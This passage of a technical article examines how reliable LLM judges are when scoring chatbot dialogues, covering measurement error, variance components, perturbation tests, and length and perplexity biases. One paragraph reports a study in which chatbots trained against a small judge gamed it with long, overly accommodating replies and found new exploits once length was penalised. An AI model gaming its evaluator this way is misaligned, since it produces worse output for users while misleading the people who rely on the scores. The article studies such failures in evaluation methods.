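| Gemma-4-31B, news summaries | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
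| GPT-5.4, news summaries | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4-31B, multi-turn answers (MT-Bench) | 0.956 | 0.623 | 0.333 |
| GPT-5.4, objective questions (JudgeBench) | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above the researchers' threshold of 0.02 in 30. In 25 of those 30, its 95% interval also excluded zero. The first two rows show why the comparison with identical runs matters. After reversal, the two judges agreed with their original scores about equally often, but Gemma had been much more consistent across identical runs, so the numbering affected it four times as much.

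A judge that occasionally reads the scale backwards can greatly weaken the correlation between a sub-dimension score and the overall score. If it reverses a random share p of the sub-dimension scores, and those scores average 3 on a five-point scale, the correlation is multiplied by (1 − 2p). With a quarter of the scores reversed, a correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.40. On the plot, the dialogues form an X, with most on the rising line and the rest on the falling one. Reading a few dialogues from the falling line should show whether their scores contradict the judge's written explanations.

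### False curves from pooled dialogues

Pooling chatbots can create a curve that none of them shows individually, just as it can create a correlation. For example, three chatbots might each show no relation between proactivity and overall scores. The first is curt and averages 2 for proactivity and 2 overall. The second is good and averages 3 and 4, and the third is pushy and often wrong and averages 4 and 2. The pooled plot has a clear hump, but making the third chatbot less pushy might not improve its overall score, because the low score could come from its wrong answers.

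Mixing topics can have the same effect. Suppose relevance scores run from 1 to 3 in casual conversations, where each point adds 0.2 to the overall score, and from 3 to 5 in technical support, where each point adds 1. The relation is linear within each topic, but the combined data show a shallow slope below 3 and a steep one above it. Mixing scores from judges with different cutpoints can also create steps and bends.

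Pooled statistics can hide such differences. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models scored material from six benchmarks. As a panel, the models were highly reliable on the pooled material, but they agreed much less on the benchmarks of open-ended quality, which are the closest to dialogue scoring.

Plotting the scores separately for each chatbot and topic shows whether the curve comes from mixing different groups of dialogues. If there are too few dialogues for that, the regression can give each group its own intercept and slope before adding squared terms. Subtracting each group's averages is not enough if the slopes differ. A curve that disappears once the groups are separated came from the mix of dialogues, but one that appears within most groups needs one of the explanations below.

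| Shape | Innocent reading | Rubric flaw | Judge bias | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening at the top or bottom | Diminishing returns | Top or bottom level too easy to reach | Generous or compressed scoring | Compare dialogues with the same extreme score in pairs |
| Step | A deliberate gate, or a task that succeeds or fails | One level adds a new requirement | Favorite numbers | Look for a gate, then split the level and see whether the jump follows the words or the number |
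| Bend | Users care more about some improvements than others | Unequal steps between levels | Different cutpoints for different scores | Check whether people's scores bend at the same place |
| Rise followed by a fall | Too much of a good thing | Scale doesn't distinguish a useful amount from an excess | Reward for a superficial feature, such as length | Have people and the judge score versions with none, some and too much |
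| Slope that depends on another sub-score | One quality matters only if another is present | One dimension's description contains another | One serious fault affects every score | Edit one quality at both levels of the other |
| Reversed slope | A dimension where high is bad, or a real trade-off | Unclear direction of the scale | Following the number instead of its description | Reverse the numbering and compare with a plain repeat |

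## What does unexplained scatter indicate?

Some dialogues will have identical sub-scores but different overall scores. For example, two conversations might both get a 4 on all nine dimensions, yet one gets a 3 overall and the other a 5. No formula based on the sub-scores, even one with squares and products, can account for that difference. For single verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto, this unexplained scatter made up 26% to 90% of the variation, depending on the judge.

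Unexplained scatter may come from hidden criteria in the judge, but it can also have several other causes. A good way to start separating them is to have the judge score the same dialogues again.

| Source of scatter | Does it return in a second run? | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | No | It shrinks when the developer averages several runs |
| Coarse scale | Often, especially at low temperature | It shrinks on a finer scale |
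| Responses the program can't read | Only if the same dialogues fail each time | The raw responses don't match the stored scores |
| Vague criteria | Partly | Rewording the rubric changes which dialogues are far from the line |
| A criterion missing from the rubric | Yes | The residuals rise or fall with some other quality, such as length |
| Weights that change with the topic | Yes | Separate regressions for each topic fit much better |

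Whether rounding error repeats across runs depends on the judge's temperature. If a dialogue deserves a 3.6, a judge that always writes its most likely score gives it a 4, with the same error of 0.4 in every run. A judge with some randomness might give it a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in the rest, which averages to 3.6 over many runs.

A judge's unreadable responses can also look like a stable opinion. In the Arena-Hard study by Feuer and colleagues, DeepSeek with reasoning failed to produce a readable score about 8% of the time when judging one set of chatbots, and 40% of the time for a newer set with a different baseline. The judge and the questions were the same, so the failure rate probably depended on the answers. Failures count as ties, so if the same answers fail in a second run, they produce the same false ties again.

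*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment where two judges debated which answer was better. If the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debate, but the program kept no record of which verdicts were defaults, so Yang and colleagues could not attribute the gain to the debate.

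Vague criteria are harder to recognize. If a rubric doesn't define "trustworthy", a judge may interpret the word differently in each run, or repeat the same odd interpretation. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had the same judges score the same material from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. The scores agreed well across scales for fairly objective tasks, but much less for open-ended chatbot answers and summaries. Rounding probably doesn't explain the difference, since the judges could use fractions on every scale. Random variation may explain part of it, because the temperature was 1.

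### How random error weakens a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how much random error weakens a correlation. Each score is the sum of a repeatable part and an error that changes from run to run:

x = t + e

y = u + f

Here x might be a relevance score and y an overall score. Their repeatable parts, t and u, are the averages the judge would give over infinitely many runs. The reliability of x is the share of its variance that comes from t. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the usual interpretation: a reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. But "true" here only means repeatable, so the 70% can include consistent bias, such as a tendency to overrate long replies.

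If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the repeatable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of x and y, which equals the covariance of t and u. They do add to the variance of each score. Write ρ for the correlation between t and u, and σ for a standard deviation:

r = ρσₜσᵤ / (σₓσᵧ)

The ratio σₜ/σₓ is the square root of the reliability of x, and σᵤ/σᵧ is the square root of the reliability of y. This gives Spearman's attenuation formula:

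r = ρ × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If two scores would correlate perfectly without measurement error, and each has a reliability of 0.7, their observed correlation is 0.7 and R² is 0.49. More than half of the variation is unexplained even though the judge has no hidden criterion. With reliabilities of 0.9, R² would be 0.81.

Reliability can be low enough for this to matter. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For a given answer, the most consistent judges gave their most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. These figures count exact matches, so they don't convert directly into reliabilities. A judge that wavers between 4 and 5 is fairly reliable if the dialogues deserve scores ranging from 1 to 5, but not if they all deserve a 4 or a 5.

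### When the errors are shared

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is doubtful when both come from one call. A judge that happens to overlook the chatbot's apology may give a low empathy score and then, a few tokens later, a low overall score. In the next run it might notice the apology and raise both. If c is the correlation between the two errors, the formula becomes:

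r = ρ√(reliability of x × reliability of y) + c√((1 − reliability of x) × (1 − reliability of y))

The table applies it to two scores with reliabilities of 0.7.

| Correlation of the repeatable parts | Correlation of the errors | Correlation of the scores | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

In the last two rows, R² would be 0.25 without error. Independent errors halve it, and strongly shared errors raise it well above 0.25. An R² from single-call scoring can therefore be too low or too high, and the scores from one run aren't enough to tell which.

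### Scoring every dialogue twice

A better design is to run the whole scoring prompt at least twice on every dialogue and compare scores within and between calls. For relevance and the overall score, the results might look like this:

| Comparison | Correlation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance in call A, relevance in call B | 0.70 | Reliability of relevance |
| Overall in call A, overall in call B | 0.70 | Reliability of the overall score |
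| Relevance and overall, both in call A | 0.78 | Their relation plus any shared error |
| Relevance in call A, overall in call B | 0.63 | Their relation, weakened by random error |

The two scores correlate at 0.78 when they come from the same call and at 0.63 when they come from separate calls. The difference comes from errors that the scores share within a call. Dividing 0.63 by √(0.70 × 0.70), where 0.70 is the reliability of each score, corrects for random error and gives 0.90. R² is therefore 0.61 within a call, 0.40 between calls, and 0.81 after correction. The corrected correlation can exceed 1 in a small sample, so it needs a confidence interval computed by resampling whole dialogues.

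With several sub-scores, the developer can average each one over half of the calls and use these averages to predict the overall score in the other half. The reliability of the overall score limits R². If a single call's overall score has a reliability of 0.7, even perfectly measured sub-scores can't explain more than 70% of its variation, so an R² of 0.6 is close to the maximum. Averaging the overall score over k calls raises its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), by the general form of the Spearman–Brown correction, so four calls would raise 0.7 to 0.90.

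The correlation between residuals from two runs shows how much of the scatter repeats. If the regression leaves 40% of the variance unexplained in each run, and the two sets of residuals correlate at 0.25, then 10% of the total variance is repeatable scatter and 30% is not. Only the repeatable 10% could come from a missing criterion or from weights that change with the topic.

That estimate is slightly too high because random error makes the regression slopes shallower, which leaves part of the judge's repeatable opinion in the residuals. In the example with a perfect underlying relation and reliabilities of 0.7, the residuals would correlate at 0.12 between runs even if the rubric left nothing out. Averaging several calls before fitting the regression reduces this effect.

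Repeated judgments reveal a judge's random error only if the judge is queried anew each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) split 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers into their sources of variation. At first, the judges appeared to have no random error, because 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies. The software that passed requests to the judges had returned stored responses instead of querying them again. Logging the identifier of each response exposed the fault. Anand also examined published papers that used LLM judges to compare AI systems, and fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

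### Variance components

Two runs of one judge can't show how much of the scatter belongs to that particular judge. For this, researchers have several judges score the same texts repeatedly and divide the total variance into components. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit described earlier, did this for the total scores of the Brazilian essays:

| Component | Variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
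| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% | Some topics get higher scores than others |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% | Some essays get higher scores from the judges in general |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | Some judges are stricter than others |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% | Some judges are stricter on certain topics |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | Judges disagree about which essays are better |
| Replication | 1,877 | 7.8% | The same judge changes its score for the same essay |

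Only the last component changes when a judge scores the same essay again. A judge's strictness moves all of its scores by the same amount, so it adds scatter to a regression only if the developer pools scores from several judges.

The components also predict how strongly scores should correlate. Between two runs of one average judge, only the replication component changes, and the judge's strictness is constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation. The two runs should therefore have a correlation of about 18,268/20,145 = 0.91. Two different judges share only the topic and essay components, so their correlation should be about 14,552/20,145 = 0.72. Averaging endless repeated calls to each judge would raise that correlation only to 0.80. The average scores of two separate panels of three judges, with one call per judge, would have a correlation of 0.89.

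Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, adds prompt wording as a source of variation. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. Three models score 120 short written requests with four versions of the same rubric, five times each. Agreement between runs of the same model and prompt is typically 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent. But the reliability of a single score is only 0.74 when disagreements between models and between prompts count as error. Five runs with one model and one prompt raise it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

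Scores also seem to vary more between real judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge. In the essay audit, the three components that involve the judge add up to about four times the replication variance.

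These figures measure disagreement about scores, not scatter around a rubric regression. If one judge likes an essay more than the others do and raises every sub-score along with the total, the judges disagree widely but the regression fits perfectly. To study the scatter, a developer can calculate the variance components of the residuals.

### Stable scores can still be wrong

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, nine of the 12 judges reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Rescoring some essays at a temperature of 0 showed that the original temperature of 0.7 had caused 38–100% of the replication variance, depending on the judge. One judge's scores were identical every time at a temperature of 0.

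Repetition did not make the scores accurate. The audit compared the judges' errors with the differences between two trained people who scored the same English essays. Even the best judge's errors were larger than those differences on three of the four writing tasks, and on one task they were nearly twice as large (3.54 points compared with 1.88).

Averaging only reduces errors that change between runs. Suppose a judge scores an essay 60 points too low on average, and its scores have a standard deviation of 40 points between runs. The typical error of one call is √(60² + 40²) ≈ 72 points. Averaging 100 calls cuts the standard deviation to 4 points, but the typical error is still √(60² + 4²) ≈ 60 points.

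Yang and colleagues found the same limit when they asked one model for several verdicts and took a majority vote. On a difficult set of paired answers, the correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Using different judges helps less than their number suggests, because they also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates the equivalent number of independent judges from the average correlation between their errors, φ:

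effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no clear gain from taking the median of several judges over using the best one, on datasets that included FED-Turn.

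### Treating unexplained variation as bias

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses the R² of the rubric regression to estimate bias. Its method first measures how far a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. It then shrinks all scores toward a central value and adds calibrated random noise. The method aims to guarantee that a bias no larger than the measured one has only a small, chosen probability of moving the final scores by more than a chosen limit.

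For formatting, they measure the movement by rewriting answers and judging them again. For hidden criteria, they calculate:

sensitivity = √(1 − R²)

The fraction of variance that a regression leaves unexplained is 1 − R². The paper takes the square root of this and describes the result as "the fraction of judgment variance attributable to factors outside the explicit rubric". The square root is actually the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the standard deviation of the overall scores. For GPT-4o-mini it is 0.51, while the regression leaves 26% of the variance unexplained. Anyone who reads 0.51 as a share of variance will think the unexplained share is about twice as large as it is.

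The phrase "attributable to factors outside the explicit rubric" is a bigger problem, because random error also lowers R². A judge that follows its rubric exactly, with reliabilities of 0.7 and independent errors, has an R² of 0.49 and a sensitivity of 0.71. By this formula, it would appear heavily influenced by hidden criteria when it has none. In their 2026 paper, Feuer and colleagues ran each judge five times to measure its random variation, which they call jitter. But they include that variation in the bias estimates instead of subtracting it, so noise that has already lowered R² seems to count twice.

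A judge can also be counted as biased for following its instructions. The experiments use Arena-Hard Auto and the schematic adherence scores from the 2025 study, so the sensitivity formula counts any unexplained reweighting specified in the prompt as a hidden influence.

The guarantee also requires a measurement of how far scores move, in score units, but √(1 − R²) has no units and is calculated without changing any answers. If the overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a sensitivity of 0.51 corresponds to residuals of about 0.31 points. Those residuals describe the scatter in one set of scores and don't show how far any score would move if a hidden influence disappeared.

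Overestimating bias would preserve the guarantee but lead to more shrinking and noise than necessary, which a cautious developer might accept. However, the formula can also underestimate bias. In Kishore's simulation, the models reward longer texts in every run and under every prompt. If such a preference raises the sub-scores and the overall score together, R² stays high and the sensitivity stays low.

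The final scores correlated 61–99% with the original rankings. Shrinking every score by the same factor never changes their order, so the ranking would stay the same even if it came entirely from bias. Feuer and colleagues nonetheless take the near-perfect correlations as evidence that the method separates real differences from bias.

Repeated scoring would give a better estimate. In the earlier example, 40% of the variance was unexplained, but only 10% of the total variance was both unexplained and repeatable. Using only the repeatable part would lower the sensitivity from √0.40 = 0.63 to √0.10 = 0.32. Even the lower figure would include the effects of changing weights as well as hidden criteria.

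### How averaging hides scatter

Scatter can also vanish from the results without any improvement in the judge. The linear R² of 0.998 for whole chatbots in the 2025 study of Arena-Hard Auto, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini's single verdicts, describes Elo ratings. These ratings, which come from chess, give each chatbot one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

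The benchmark treats each verdict as a win or a loss and counts strong preferences three times. It then finds the ratings that best fit these results and converts them to predicted win rates against the baseline model.

Each rating combines verdicts on 500 questions, and that alone can remove nearly all the scatter. Suppose single verdicts have a variance of 1, of which 0.10 comes from lasting differences between chatbots, 0.30 comes from differences between individual answers, and 0.60 can't be explained by the sub-scores. The sub-scores fully explain the first two parts, so R² is 0.40. Averaging over 500 questions leaves the first part at 0.10 but shrinks the other two to 0.0006 and 0.0012, if they are independent from one question to the next. R² then rises to 0.1006/0.1018, or about 0.99.

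Feuer and colleagues blame the Elo rating system, which forces the results into a consistent order. If A beats B and B beats C, the ratings must put A above C, even if C actually beats A. But Arena-Hard Auto compares every chatbot with the same baseline, so its verdicts cannot contain such cycles. Averaging is the simpler explanation. Averaging each chatbot's raw verdicts without converting them to Elo ratings, then refitting the regression, would test this directly.

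R² also depends on the number of chatbots. The first set in the study lists 12, including the baseline. If the regression used one row for each of the other 11, five columns of random numbers would give an average R² of 0.5. The formula with squares and products has 20 terms and would fit 11 rows perfectly whatever the data, which may be why its reported R² is 1.000. The linear formula's R² of 0.998 is still far above chance, although including a very weak chatbot such as OPT-125m makes a close fit easier.

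The Elo result shows that chatbots with better sub-scores also get better overall ratings, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdict on any single answer follows from that answer's sub-scores. The ranking may still be right, because averaging is a legitimate way to remove random error. In a small test with 11 chatbots and four judges, Anand found that judges that compared answers in pairs ranked the chatbots almost identically. One judge's results, averaged over enough questions, would have had a reliability of about 0.99.

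When the judges scored answers one at a time, their disagreements about particular chatbots were much larger, and no number of questions could average them away:

highest possible reliability with one judge = V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

Here V_s is the variance between chatbots and V_sj is the variance from judges favoring different chatbots. With six current judges and MT-Bench questions, the limit on reliability was 0.80. More questions would bring the reliability closer to 0.80 but never above it.

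Averages also keep a little random error, which matters when chatbots have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, repeated its judging ten times on 200 examples per task. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the scores of neighboring models in the ranking were often no further apart than that.

The same averaging can hide differences between topics. A chatbot that handles technical support well and casual conversation badly might have middling averages on every sub-score and a middling overall rating, which are consistent with each other.

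## Can a judge pass the check and still be wrong?

A judge's scores can agree with each other, and so give a high R², even when all of them are wrong. Suppose a judge's five sub-scores and its overall score each reflect only the length of the chatbot's replies, plus random error. If length has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.25, the sub-scores predict the overall score with an R² of 0.76. But if length correlates at only 0.2 with the quality that users care about, the overall score correlates with that quality at only 0.18.

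Scoring every dialogue twice wouldn't expose a judge that scores by reply length, because the replies are just as long the second time. Requesting each score in a separate call wouldn't expose it either. A judge that bases every score on one general impression also passes the check, because its sub-scores then track the aggregate. To catch such judges, a developer has to change the dialogues and see which scores change, or compare the scores with human ratings.

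### Scores that add up without responding

Bhat and Varma (2026), in *What makes the whole?*, examined whether judges build their overall scores from their sub-scores. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets covering summaries, dialogues and essays. They used four tests to check whether the sub-scores could reproduce the overall score, whether the inferred weights were stable and similar to people's, whether the sub-scores were useful for diagnosis, and whether the judges' scores changed when a text got worse on one trait.

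The judges did very well on the first test, with R² values from 0.755 to 0.934. But the traits that mattered most to them hardly matched the ones that mattered most to people, with a Kendall's τ between −0.07 and 0.20 for the two rankings. For rankings without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so judges and people agreed on which of two traits mattered more about 47% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this disagreement could be noise, since weights are unstable when sub-scores overlap and a short list of traits has few pairs. With four traits, reversing one pair changes τ by 0.33.

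Bhat and Varma degraded one trait at a time and found that a judge's sub-dimension scores can track its overall score without responding properly to the change. This is possible because a regression weight describes how scores vary together across ordinary texts. If a judge bases both its relevance score and its overall score on fluency, relevance will get a large weight. Making the replies less relevant but equally fluent may then change neither score.

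Bhat and Varma also found that rubric structure accounted for 38.4% of the variance in how judges combined their scores, compared with 2.2% for the choice of model. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that a rubric's content affected judges' strictness more than its layout, the aggregation rule or the judge model did. Bhat and Varma's percentages depend on which models and rubrics they compared. In the Arena-Hard Auto study, which used a single rubric, R² differed greatly between judges, so the choice of model can matter too.

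### A perturbation test, step by step

The earlier test for halo, which changed one quality of a dialogue at a time, is a perturbation test. The same method can check the regression's predictions. For non-repetition, it could work like this:

1. Choose 50 dialogues that the judge has given a 4 or 5 for non-repetition, so that the score has room to fall. Then score them twice more without changing anything. The scores used for choosing the dialogues make a poor baseline because some were high by luck.
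2. Add the same sentence, such as "Let me know if you have any other questions", to the end of six replies in each dialogue.
3. Ask people to rate both versions, to confirm that the new one is more repetitive and no worse in other ways.
4. Before running the judge, write down which scores should fall, by how much, and which should stay the same.
5. Score the damaged dialogues with the same prompt, and compare the changes with those between the two unchanged runs.

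People's ratings supply the predicted fall in non-repetition, and the regression supplies the predicted fall in the overall score. Suppose the regression gives non-repetition a weight of 0.4, relevance 0.3 and empathy 0.2, in points of overall score per point of sub-score. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Predicted change | Change between unchanged runs | Change after damage |
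|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repetition | −2.0 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Relevance | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Empathy | 0 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Overall | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The judge penalized the repetition, but it also lowered the empathy score although every sympathetic remark was still there, which is a halo effect. The overall score fell by only 0.2, whereas the regression predicts a fall of 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86 from the sub-scores the judge reported. If the changes in single dialogues have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error for 50 dialogues is about 0.22, so the measured fall is compatible with no change and far from 0.86. The regression fitted ordinary dialogues well but failed to predict the overall score when only one thing in the dialogues changed.

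Damaging a dialogue by repeating sentences also makes it longer. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses repeated sentences to test whether a judge prefers longer text, since a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding words that add nothing.

*BMMS* (2026), a set of measures of whether language models comply with policies, combines a correlation limit with a perturbation test. It admits a new dimension only if the dimension's correlation with every existing one is below 0.60 and its scores change when researchers change the behavior it is supposed to measure. Random scores would pass the first requirement but should fail the second.

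### What perturbation tests have found

Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of damage to whole dialogues, such as replacing some utterances, duplicating them or making the speaker contradict itself. Of the 30 models they compared, ChatGPT had the highest average correlation with the reference scores for whole dialogues, at 0.64. Yet the score that the damage was meant to lower fell by more than the threshold in only 22% of cases, on average. Llama-2-Chat-13B had a lower correlation, 0.52, but its score fell by more than the threshold in 39% of cases. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT wrote ratings from 1 to 5, while the open models' scores were their probabilities of answering "Yes".

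The predictions can also be doubtful. Zhang and colleagues counted a self-contradiction as detected if the engagingness score fell, which happened in 7.5% of cases for ChatGPT. Many people would expect a contradiction to make a dialogue less coherent but not necessarily less engaging.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, checked their predictions more thoroughly. They applied 18 kinds of damage to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and had LLM judges score the results on 11 criteria. Forty annotators reviewed a sample and decided which criteria each kind of damage should affect. When the annotators had detailed definitions, 94.4% of their judgments matched the researchers' expectations. The table shows how far some of GPT-3.5's scores fell.

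| Damage | Grammaticality | Simplicity | Informativeness | Non-contradiction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.54 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 3.09 |
| A deleted sentence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A conflicting fact lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, even though the grammar was fine. If half of a dataset contained such errors, all the scores would fall together and the regression would fit extremely well. Deleting a sentence barely affected the informativeness score. GPT-4 detected the intended damage better but also changed the other scores more. Both models are old, and none of the texts were dialogues.

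*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates damaged and harmlessly altered versions of the material, has a separate model check them, and runs the judge again. On multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10, three judges lowered their scores for 47% to 69% of the damaged versions, with any decrease counted as a success. In one audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge missed every violation of a required format. Reordering the rubric, which shouldn't matter, changed 15.9% of its scores by more than a point, compared with 4.0% when the input stayed the same.

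The smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, was the most stable on these conversations but the worst at detecting damage. A judge that gives every dialogue a 7 would be perfectly stable, so stability means little if the judge can't detect damage. Switching the model that generated the damaged versions also changed detection rates by 7.5 percentage points on average.

Researchers can also keep the dialogue the same and reverse the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports such a test on 1,000 health conversations. The judge's verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with responses from Gemma and 32.2% with responses from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, although the researchers checked them by hand. Even so, rates this low suggest that the judge often rated the response as a whole instead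 of applying the criterion.

### Length and predictability

Length is especially troublesome because it can affect every dimension at once. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with people on individual criteria and found that, on most of them, most judges preferred the longer response more often than people did. Padding can also have little effect on scores until there is a lot of it. In *RubricRobustness* (2026), scores on two popular benchmarks fell sharply when statements were replaced by their opposites, but irrelevant text often had to affect over 35% of the sentences before scores fell by a quarter.

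A developer can estimate how much of a correlation comes from length with a partial correlation:

r without length = (r_xy − r_xL × r_yL) / √((1 − r_xL²)(1 − r_yL²))

If the sub-score, the overall score and reply length all correlate with each other at 0.8, the partial correlation between the two scores, controlling for length, is 0.16/0.36 = 0.44, and R² falls from 0.64 to 0.20. Controlling for length can overcorrect, since thorough answers are often longer and may be better. Comparing the judge's preference for length with people's, as in *PRIMEAPE*, avoids that problem but needs human labels.

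Training a chatbot to score well with a judge shows the effect such a preference can have. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. A judge compared each prediction with the real reply and scored it separately for similar meaning and complete information. The researchers chose these two criteria because a stronger judge's scores for them had correlations above 0.5 with people's ratings, and the training judge agreed fairly well with the stronger one.

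During training, the total score of the version that reasoned before replying rose to about 1.8 out of 2. But in blind comparisons with real human replies, the judge-trained models won none, while the original model had won 36.5%. The trained models wrote long, overly accommodating replies full of repeated affirmations. Adding a reward based on length only led them to exploit the judge in other ways. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the same exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

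Predictability is another shared influence. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word of a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

In 2024, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* reported that GPT-4 favored low-perplexity summaries more than experts did. Its scores also varied with the perplexity of the source document, which does not measure the summary's quality. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found a similar preference in most of the judges it tested, and suggested that judges favor their own writing because it is familiar. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) predicted that the bias would be stronger for criteria that have little to do with fluent wording, such as whether a text covers all the data.

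Low perplexity is somewhat related to quality, though. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) found that for criteria about the text itself, perplexity correlated with people's ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for scores from a prompted judge. But on the Topical-Chat dialogues, perplexity reached only 0.19, while judges with a full rubric reached 0.43. A judge that relied mainly on predictability would therefore have a poor basis for scoring dialogue.

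Later work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), responses from a judge's own model family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for other responses. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference for the judge's own family by 61%, though the study doesn't establish whether predictability causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable outputs, clearly on a coding benchmark but barely on a health one. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, differences in perplexity correlated with a judge's preferences at only −0.3 to −0.4.

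### How dialogue judges compare with people

The DSTC12 results show how much a judge's accuracy can vary between dimensions. The table gives Spearman correlations with the students' ratings for the Llama-3-8B baseline, whose prompt appeared earlier, and a competing judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, whose prompt described the score levels.

| Dimension | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.12 |
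| Trust | −0.11 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 |

With 120 conversations, a correlation between about −0.18 and 0.18 is compatible with no relation. Six of the baseline's ten correlations are in that range. A developer could reasonably use the baseline's overall score as weak evidence about a conversation, but has almost no reason to trust its scores for empathy or skill.

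The official ranking averaged the absolute values of the correlations, because some teams might have reversed a scale. The baseline scores 0.168 by this method, but 0.122 if the signs are kept. The students' ratings contain error, since only one student rated each conversation. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only 0.71. Rating error could therefore explain part of the shortfall, but hardly all of it.

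Mendonça and colleagues also noticed that all the automatic methods favored Mistral relative to the other chatbots, while people ranked it much lower. They think this probably explains why correlations were lower on the test conversations than on the development conversations. The automatic methods agreed with each other here but not with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in the subtitle of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*: "Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment".

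The DSTC12 judges were small because the competition limited entrants to models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, used newer judges on simulated therapy sessions. The sessions followed motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 dialogues on the same six qualities as the judges. These are the Pearson correlations between the judges and the experts:

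| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Adherence to motivational interviewing | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

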